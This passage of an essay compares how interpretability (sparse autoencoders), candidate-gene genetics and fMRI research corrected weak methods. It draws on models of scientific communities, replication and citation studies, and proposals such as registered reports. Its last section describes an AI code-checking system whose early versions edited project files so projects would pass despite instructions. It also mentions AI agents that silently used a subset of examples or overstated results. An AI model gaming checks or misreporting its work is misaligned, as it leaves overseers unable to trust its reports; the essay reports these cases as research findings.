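Simulations can show only that the process could happen. As evidence that something like it does happen, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, and it did not improve over those five decades despite complaints about low power. The theory predicts this result, but we would also expect it if larger studies were too expensive. In a later simulation, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), Smaldino and two other colleagues found that reforms to publishing and funding can slow the decline in research quality.

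The model fits interpretability less well than psychology. Interpretability researchers publish negative results, often about their own methods. SAEs also rose and ran into trouble within about two years, which is too short for students to found many new laboratories. But researchers can copy a successful group's habits much faster than that. The model predicts that groups with weaker controls will publish more and that their habits will spread to other groups. Testing these predictions would require a record of who trained with whom and which controls each paper used.

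### Dividing the work

None of this shows how many people should work on a promising method. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that a community can do badly even if every member makes a sensible choice. If everyone picks the method that looks slightly better, nobody will be working on the other one when the first fails. In Kitcher's example, geophysicists in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but it was good that a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift.

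Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. The first few people on a method help the most, and each further person adds less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 chemists, that the first method would succeed 60% of the time with unlimited staff and the second 30%, and that at most one of them can work. If *n* chemists use the first method, the chance that someone succeeds is

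$$0.6\,(1-e^{-0.2n})+0.3\,(1-e^{-0.2(20-n)})$$

With all 20 on the better method, this is 59%. With 12 on the better method and 8 on the worse one, it is 79%.

Ambition can produce something close to this division. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Chemists will then leave a crowded method for one with fewer competitors. With the same numbers, they stop moving once 15 are on the better method and 5 on the other. Each of the 15 has a 3.8% chance of the prize, which would fall to 3.5% if they switched. The community's chance of success is then 76%, close to the highest possible. Kitcher argues that selfish people can do more for the community than people who simply use the best method. The example assumes that the chemists have a fair idea of each method's chances.

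Concentrating on one method is sometimes right. Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until enough people work on them. If even the whole community is too small to get the most out of one method, everyone should work on the more promising one. This is perhaps the best general defence of concentrating on SAEs in early 2024, when the field was still small and training SAEs on large models took teams of engineers. It is a weaker reason for not comparing SAEs with probes, which took far fewer people.

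If a neglected method needs many people, a single researcher who leaves a crowded approach for it can't make it work, but a laboratory head who moves a whole group might. Kitcher therefore sees some use in laboratory heads having this power. Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted as a group in 2025, when it gave SAE research a lower priority.

Kitcher predicts that prize-seeking researchers will avoid a method as more people take it up, while Fujimura predicts that its growing popularity will attract researchers. Comparing the number of researchers who enter SAE research each year with the number already in it could help decide between these predictions, but existing headcounts are far too rough. Each effect may also dominate at a different time, with popularity attracting researchers at first and deterring them later.

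### When more communication makes a group less reliable

Kitcher's chemists need to know roughly what others are doing. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes a case where researchers would do better to know less. Four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, can use an old treatment or a new one. They know how well the old one works. The new one is better, but they only have estimates of the probability that it is, which are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% respectively. Each uses the treatment they think is more likely to be better, so only C and D try the new one.

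By bad luck, both get disappointing results. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6. D started with odds of 0.66/0.34. After hearing both results, D has odds of

$$\frac{0.66}{0.34}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2\approx 0.86$$

This corresponds to a probability of 46%, so D gives up on the new treatment. The other three started out less confident, and now they all prefer the old one too. They learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one, so they will never discover their mistake. If D had not heard about C's result, D would still have put the probability at 56% and run another trial, which might have corrected the mistake. The chance that both C and D get disappointing results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

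Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. Researchers arranged in a circle, who saw only their two neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of six researchers, those with fewer connections were generally slower but more reliable, because a run of bad luck misled only part of the group.

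Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2016) showed that this result depends heavily on the treatments' success rates and the number of researchers. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501, so even 1,000 trials per researcher in each round gave the group little evidence about which was better. Raising the new treatment's rate to 0.51 shrank the circle's advantage in a group of six to about two percentage points, and at 0.53 the advantage disappeared. With the original success rates and 100 researchers, the circle always found the better treatment and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time, but the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

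Limited communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, the group is small and data is scarce. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues recommend collecting more data or having researchers try options they don't currently favour. They also point to other models in which well-connected groups do better, for example when some members are biased. A related result from Zollman's 2010 model, that a community benefits if its members disagree for a while, seems more robust. Either limited communication or stubbornness can keep them disagreeing.

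Zollman's model explains over-investment in SAEs poorly, although the small, closely connected interpretability community of 2023 and 2024 may seem to fit its conditions. Researchers in the model go wrong by abandoning a good new method too early. If the new method is worse, they always find out in the end, because using it shows them how well it works. Much SAE research in 2024 lacked this feedback, since researchers could improve sparsity and reconstruction without learning whether SAEs did better than probes. The model is more useful as a warning about the reaction to the negative results of 2025, which a connected community could have taken too seriously. If that happened, groups that paid less attention to those results should later find uses for SAEs that the others missed.

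### Citations and reputation

Real researchers learn about much of the evidence through citations, which may be a poor guide to it. *Pandora's Box* describes three projects that repeated experiments from leading journals. They replicated 39% of the psychology findings, 61% of 18 economics findings, and 62% of 21 findings from *Nature* and *Science*. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found that, of the original papers, those that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and that the failed replications did not change this difference.

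Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that citations fell by an average of 14% after the failure, with the decline growing over time. The two studies can be reconciled, because a paper that would have had 100 citations a year and now has 86 is still cited far more than a more reliable one with 50, and a 14% change is hard to detect in a small sample. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) reports that citations don't predict whether a finding will replicate, so it is unclear how generally unreliable papers are cited more.

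Who reports a failure also matters. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) describes three experiments in which belief in a refuted finding fell sharply when the refutation appeared in the same journal as the original, and when the original researchers accepted it. By this reasoning, a negative result from a team that had built SAEs should have changed more minds than the same result from an outsider. Citations of the 2025 comparisons could test this, because *AxBench* came mostly from outside the SAE community and DeepMind's report came from inside it.

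Citations can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Steven Greenberg (2009) identified three ways this happens: researchers cite papers that support a belief and ignore those that weaken it, they write further papers that repeat the belief without adding data, and repeated citation leads people to treat a hypothesis as fact. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applied Greenberg's method to 51 studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but an article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations in a network of 72 papers. Some of this difference is natural, since surgeons reporting results compare them with those of other surgeons, but the difference is large.

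Someone could repeat Greenberg's analysis for the claim that SAE features are the ones a model actually uses. The original SAE papers were fairly careful about this claim. If Greenberg's pattern applies, later papers will cite them for stronger claims than they made, and will rarely cite the experiments with random networks. Whoever does this would have to read each citation in context rather than just count citations, because critics and believers may cite the same paper.

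Reputation may influence which ideas researchers are willing to challenge. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied fields in the life sciences in which a star scientist had died early. Afterwards, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more and drew on different earlier work. Because the timing of an early death has little to do with the state of a field, this is better evidence of cause and effect than comparing fields with and without stars. The findings suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leaders.

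Dan Hendrycks made a similar complaint about admiration for Chris Olah in interpretability. The study predicts that newcomers with different methods should appear when a leading figure leaves a topic. Neel Nanda's move away from fundamental SAE research in 2025 is one possible test. But Nanda stayed in the field and gave reasons for the move, so any newcomers might have been responding to those reasons rather than to his departure from the topic.

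## What sped and what slowed correction in the three fields

Interpretability researchers compared SAEs with simpler methods less than two years after the first SAE papers, while researchers argued about 5-HTTLPR and stress for more than fifteen years. How much faster interpretability appears to correct itself depends a good deal on which events one picks as the start and the end.

### Measuring the delays

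| Method or claim | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Bricken and colleagues' paper, October 2023 | Probing comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | 16 months |
| SAEs | The same paper | Partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, February 2026 | 28 months |
| 5-HTTLPR and stress | Caspi and colleagues' paper, 2003 | Null meta-analysis by Risch and colleagues, 2009 | 6 years |
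| 5-HTTLPR and stress | The same paper | Border and colleagues' large test, 2019 | 16 years |
| fMRI, uncorrected thresholds | Dead salmon poster, 2009 | Most studies report a correction, 2017 | 8 years |
| fMRI, small samples | Button and colleagues' warning, 2013 | Marek and colleagues' estimates, 2022 | 9 years |
| fMRI, cluster tests | Underlying methods, 1990s | Tests on real scans, 2015 | About 20 years |

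Neuroimaging has no single correction delay because critics found separate mistakes at different times. The periods in the table also measure different things. Cluster tests went twenty years without a proper check on real scans, while most researchers took eight years to act on a famous warning.

The delays in the other fields are longer if counted from an earlier start. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had applied SAEs to a language model by 2022, so the shorter SAE delay could be over two years. Border's test came 23 years after the first report on 5-HTTLPR and personality, in 1996. But Bricken and colleagues included a null control in their original paper, so in one sense the delay for SAEs was zero. The 28 months to the work by Korznikov and colleagues are the time it took for someone to run one particular control, not the time SAEs went without any.

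Most of these end dates mark a test, but correction comes only when researchers stop relying on what failed, which is harder to date. Socol and colleagues were still testing candidate genes in August 2026, and Anthropic was still using SAEs in June 2026. The SAE case is less worrying because SAEs had done badly at some tasks but remained useful for others.

### Comparing the factors

The table below gives a judgement of how each factor affected the speed of correction. High confidence means counts or experiments support the effect, and low confidence means the evidence is mostly opinion or the cases conflict. The three fields differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

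| Factor | SAEs | Candidate genes | Neuroimaging | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for tests | Backers of SAEs also paid for tests | Tests reused large cohorts | Tests reused public scans | Low |
| Selective publication | Little sign of delay | Slowed correction | Probably slowed it | High for genes, moderate for imaging, low for SAEs |
| Open models and shared data | Sped it | Sped it | Sped it | Moderate |
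| Prestige of a few people | Worked both ways | Probably slowed it | Unclear | Low |
| Short or small projects | Worked both ways | Slowed it | Slowed it | Moderate |
| Developers testing their own methods | Sped it, but late | Others ran the main tests | Sped it | Moderate |
| Cost of a decisive test | Low | Very high | High for small effects | Moderate |
| Ready alternative | For detection, not discovery | Sped it once GWAS arrived | Better statistics, same scanners | Moderate |
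| Common score | None | Replication, often ignored | Error rates, measured late | Low |

### Funding

In interpretability, many of the same organisations funded both SAE research and the tests that produced unfavourable results for it. DeepMind employed the team that compared SAEs with probes on harmful requests. The large probing study came from Neel Nanda's stream at MATS, which had also supported early SAE research. This makes it hard to argue that funders protected the method. They may have slowed correction by supporting so much SAE research before anyone asked for a comparison, but public funding figures are too rough to show this.

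In genetics and neuroimaging, some of the most important tests reused data that others had collected for broader purposes. Border's team relied heavily on UK Biobank, and Eklund and colleagues downloaded scans that other laboratories had shared. No funder had to decide that candidate genes or cluster tests deserved an expensive study of their own.

Withdrawing funding doesn't necessarily end a weak line of research. Advisers told NIMH, a major funder, not to pursue the old candidate genes, but researchers elsewhere could keep studying them because adding a gene to an existing study costs so little.

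### Publication

The best evidence that selective publication slowed correction comes from genetics. Reports of new gene-by-environment interactions were positive much more often than attempts to replicate them, so the published literature looked far more convincing than the data justified. But Risch's, Culverhouse's and Border's teams did publish null results, and candidate gene studies still continued. Selective publication helps explain why people believed the early findings, but it is a weaker explanation for why some researchers kept using the method after the failures were public.

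In neuroimaging, Bennett's team apparently struggled to publish the salmon study, and Eklund's early results on false positives attracted little attention until a more prestigious journal published a later version. Both cases suggest that difficulty getting published or noticed slowed correction, but they are only two cases.

Interpretability researchers could publish negative results quickly. In 2025, Smith and colleagues posted their results on SAEs to a forum because they did not think them a good fit for a paper. Google DeepMind's team had done the same in 2024 with replications and negative results that did not meet its standard for a paper. The forum featured the 2025 post partly because it reported negative results. Researchers could also publish such work in formal venues. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published Kantamneni and colleagues in 2025 and listed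 Korznikov and colleagues in its 2026 programme.

However, informal results are easy to miss. In the same forum discussion, a researcher recalled comparing several ways of finding directions in a model during MATS in 2023. Linear probes classified text well but were no good for steering, while subtracting one class's average activation from the other's worked well for both. The results appeared only as a figure in a larger paper, and the researcher later thought they should have received more attention. *AxBench* reported a similar pattern in 2025. The 2023 team had tested some of the baselines that researchers later compared with SAEs, but not SAEs themselves, which were only just becoming known.

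*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) argues that this problem is widespread. Useful criticisms and replications are scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where other researchers may never find them. Peer review doesn't always help. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a network. A third team later found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

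Researchers also have more reason to invent methods than to test them. Orgad, Barez and colleagues complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that reviewers can accept a paper for a new method without evidence that it is useful, yet may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining AI from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed new methods and 11% included user studies. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25. They also don't show that this field is unusual, because papers on other kinds of machine learning may propose new methods just as often.

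### Laboratory life

Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, which companies usually keep private for their best models. Outsiders could not test the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs that two groups had released for Gemma and Llama models. Access alone was not enough, since no large comparison followed in 2023 even though Huben and colleagues had published their code and used open models that year.

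The influence of a few well-known people is harder to judge. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and mentoring of many young researchers. This is one researcher's impression, though it resembles Dan Hendrycks's complaint about admiration for Chris Olah. Even if Nanda's influence helped SAEs spread, it also helped correct the enthusiasm for them. Nanda gave an invited workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), on how well they worked and their biggest problems, then co-wrote the probing study and led DeepMind's change of direction. Fame may have done more harm in genetics, where the 2003 stress paper had thousands of citations before and after the null results.

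Short projects affected correction differently across the three fields. A candidate gene study of a few hundred people, or a brain-scanning study of 25, is often too small to settle its question, and running many such studies gives researchers more chances to find something by luck. In interpretability, a newcomer can run a sound comparison between an SAE and a probe in a few weeks, since both use the same stored activations. The study by Kantamneni and colleagues grew out of a two-week sprint. Short projects in interpretability slowed correction mainly when researchers used them to make another SAE variant.

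Experiments by Eriksson and Simpson suggest that developers who test their own methods may persuade people more easily. SAE developers did much of the critical work in 2025, and Thomas Nichols, an expert on the statistics of brain imaging, helped expose the failure of cluster tests. But developers who are willing to test a method don't always test it early. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 measuring sparsity and reconstruction error, and Bricken and colleagues found their own null control reassuring.

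### Costs, alternatives and scores

The field whose tests were easiest to run produced them soonest. A reliable test of a depression gene needs tens of thousands of people, while a null control for an SAE needs a few hours on one GPU. But researchers can ignore an easy test, as many fMRI researchers did with the corrections their software already offered.

Shared data made tests easier to run in all three fields, which is probably the most consistent pattern. But critics who use the same resource, as many critics of SAEs did with Gemma Scope, can repeat the same mistake.

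A ready alternative seems to have mattered most in genetics, where genome-wide studies gave researchers another way to find genes. In interpretability, linear probes were available before SAEs became popular, but they could replace SAEs only for concepts that were already labelled. Researchers who wanted to discover unknown concepts had no obvious alternative. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) suggested parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, but acknowledged that it was not yet scalable or robust enough to show that it solved the problems with SAEs.

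Moshkovitz and colleagues emphasise that researchers who explain AI systems have no common score for judging progress. Deep learning also developed through trial and error before anyone had a good theory of it, but its researchers could see whether a new method made better predictions. The same team surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods, and 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. When asked why they had chosen a method, 47% mentioned its popularity and 29% its rigorous research backing.

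The survey is small, but it suggests that a method can become popular without strong evidence. A common score would not necessarily prevent that. Geneticists could clearly test whether an association replicated in a new sample, yet they were the slowest to abandon their failed claims.

### Was the delay for SAEs too long?

Some forum critics found the failure of SAEs unsurprising. Saliency maps had already failed checks against random networks, and by 2019 researchers had learned to compare probes with simple controls. They thought the interpretability community should have talked much more about how it does science, given how long it took someone to draw attention to the problem.

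The usual reply is that exploration needs time, as Richard Ngo argued in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Another version appears in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a forum dialogue held soon after Anthropic's first SAE paper. One participant, though sceptical of the field, was happy to support promising work before it could compete with other methods, as a government might subsidise a young industry, but still wanted researchers to use interpretability for something practical and compare it with the alternatives.

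The idea of a practical comparison was already circulating in late 2023. Researchers can reasonably keep exploring a method that doesn't yet beat its rivals, but they should still find out how far behind it is. The critics' complaint also needs some qualification, because some researchers later examined their own work. By December 2025, Nanda's team had publicly described its reliance on reconstruction error as a mistake. Looking back, Sharkey thought that knowing more about computational neuroscience would have saved interpretability researchers some time, but not a huge amount.

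For probing, testing SAEs in early 2024 would probably have given much the same answer as later tests, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer SAE designs were not significantly better at probing than older ones. This weakens a harder objection to early testing, which is that a bad result might have put people off a new method before anyone had improved it. In Zollman's model, a group gives up on a good treatment in this way after a run of bad luck. Marks also doubted that interpretability had to be nearly complete before it could help, and argued that if it would ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful.

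The case for waiting is stronger for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen found that better labels made SAE features much more effective, though still less effective than prompting. An early test could therefore have made a problem with the labels look like a problem with SAEs.

Correction may have been slow because researchers had to build the tools first. This explains much of the delay in genetics, where nobody could run Border's test before very large samples existed, and some of it in neuroimaging, where Eklund and colleagues needed hundreds of shared scans. It also explains part of the SAE delay, since large public collections of SAEs for modern models appeared in 2024 and the main comparisons followed early the next year. But a team could have made a smaller comparison in 2023, when Huben and colleagues could train an SAE in under an hour. Sceptics might have dismissed a result from a small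 model, but it would have given researchers a reason to repeat the test once larger SAEs were available.

Sixteen months may also just be fast. Sharkey borrows from Thomas Kuhn to describe the history of SAEs as an ordinary scientific cycle, in which researchers work within a shared approach, solve some problems, and gradually collect others they can't solve. In his account, the problems with SAEs included unclear definitions of a feature and features that SAEs missed, and DeepMind's results in March 2025 were the last straw. Nanda's talk shows that well-known researchers were discussing weaknesses before the main comparisons appeared.

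This was fast by the standards of genetics, but correction should be faster in interpretability, where tests cost much less and don't require recruiting patients. Even a short delay can affect many projects in a field growing this quickly. The delay seems short for science in general but longer than necessary for SAEs. Some researchers now worry that people are giving up on SAEs too quickly. For example, agarriga, who personally got no use out of SAEs, thinks that people who tell others to abandon them are overcorrecting.

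### Registered reports

The best evidence for a remedy comes from psychology. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

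Suppose that researchers report every result, that a share *p* of their hypotheses are true, and that their studies have power *W* and a significance threshold of 5%. The share of positive results is then

$$pW+(1-p)\times0.05$$

If half of the hypotheses are true and the power is 80%, we should expect 42.5% of results to be positive, which is close to the figure for registered reports. Reaching 96% would require a power of at least 96% and almost no false hypotheses. Few psychologists would claim to meet those conditions, so selective reporting or flexible analysis probably accounts for many of the positive results in ordinary papers.

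Still, people may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses or for replications they expect to fail, which would make the format look more effective than it is. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary ones to try to make the comparison fairer. The registered reports again supported fewer hypotheses. Their data and materials were also more openly available, and their citation rates were similar. O'Mahony concluded that the format appears to work as intended but that its causal effect remains uncertain.

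Registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study whatever it finds, would have suited candidate gene studies well. In interpretability, they would suit a comparison between SAEs and probes on tasks chosen in advance, but not a search for unexpected features. They would probably also help less in interpretability, because researchers there already publish negative results. Guaranteed publication also can't help much if nobody proposes the comparison.

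### Shared benchmarks and minimum baselines

Orgad and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers must usually show gains on established benchmarks, and that the field has moved from simple tests, such as recognising handwritten digits, to more realistic ones. Interpretability now has some shared tests too. One of them, MIB, gives researchers a common way to compare methods for locating circuits and causal variables, which they previously lacked.

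There is some evidence that benchmarks affect what researchers do. After *AxBench* reported that SAEs steered badly, Jørgensen and Hansen worked on a weakness it had exposed and measured their progress against its scores. But a bad benchmark can mislead a whole field at once, as the faulty measures in *SAEBench* could have done. Interpretability benchmarks are also hard to design, because researchers can't be sure what algorithm a normally trained network has learned, and a network forced to use a known algorithm may no longer resemble a normal one. *SynthSAEBench* avoids the first problem by using artificial activations, but these may not fully resemble a normal network's.

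A minimum baseline is a simpler rule that requires researchers to try an obvious method before claiming that a new one is useful. Nanda's team adopted a version of this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, but nobody has measured whether it has improved the team's work. In genetics, other journals went on publishing candidate-gene studies after *Behavior Genetics* tightened its policy on them in 2011, so a baseline requirement would probably need support from most of the important conferences. It still wouldn't apply to forum posts.

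The requirement could apply only to claims of practical usefulness, while a paper that claims to have discovered a mechanism would need a null control and a test of its predictions instead. This would partly answer the objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the required comparisons reward scores over understanding.

### Checklists and continuous review

Orgad and colleagues propose a checklist for making interpretability more useful. Researchers should choose a specific problem and audience, say what action their findings make possible, and test that action on large models and realistic data. To succeed, the result should beat standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning and hold up when the settings change. Moshkovitz and colleagues also offer a checklist, with more emphasis on defining what an explanation is for.

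Both checklists are only proposals, and they may be hard to follow. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable. Neuroimaging researchers got a checklist for reporting their methods in 2008, but many studies over the next few years still didn't report a correction for multiple comparisons. The checklist may have helped, but it didn't solve the problem by itself.

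Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people can attach criticisms, replications and partial results to a paper at any time, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. They think a loose approach helped interpretability in its early years, and they warn against treating any checklist as proof of quality. Such a platform might have made the 2023 comparison of baselines easier to find. It would depend on researchers making the effort to contribute, and its effect is also untested.

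### AI agents that rerun the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that checks interpretability research by running its code. They tried it on 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of these, ten replications of established research and ten open-ended investigations. The other ten were code repositories written by people.

The system checks whether a project's claims fit its evidence, whether the code runs and reproduces the results, and whether the findings hold for new models or data. A human expert judged each project with the same checklist. The system and the experts agreed more than 80% of the time on each part of the evaluation. When the system could not run code, or had only the written report, agreement fell to about 45% on average.

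The experts found 87 problems. The system found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. In one project, an AI agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between its proposed circuit and the full model. The system got 0.72, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. A person reading only the report could easily miss this problem. In another project, the report claimed that the evidence strongly supported a circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's.

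The system was also faster. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for repositories written by people. The system usually needed less than half an hour for the AI-generated projects and about an hour for the others.

These results somewhat overstate the system's advantage. Bai and colleagues ran it three times and counted a problem if any run found one, while each project had only one human expert. The experts also co-wrote the paper and helped judge whether the system's findings were correct. Early versions of the system sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter instructions and file restrictions mostly stopped this. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this is a poor estimate of the rate in published research because AI agents produced two-thirds of the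 projects.

An automatic check of this kind could catch broken code, missing experiments and exaggerated claims before other researchers build on them. It would have helped less with the main weakness of early SAE research. Bricken and colleagues' paper did not test an SAE against a linear probe, so even a perfect reproduction of its results would not show how the two compare. Someone would have to ask the agent to add that baseline as well as rerun the existing code.
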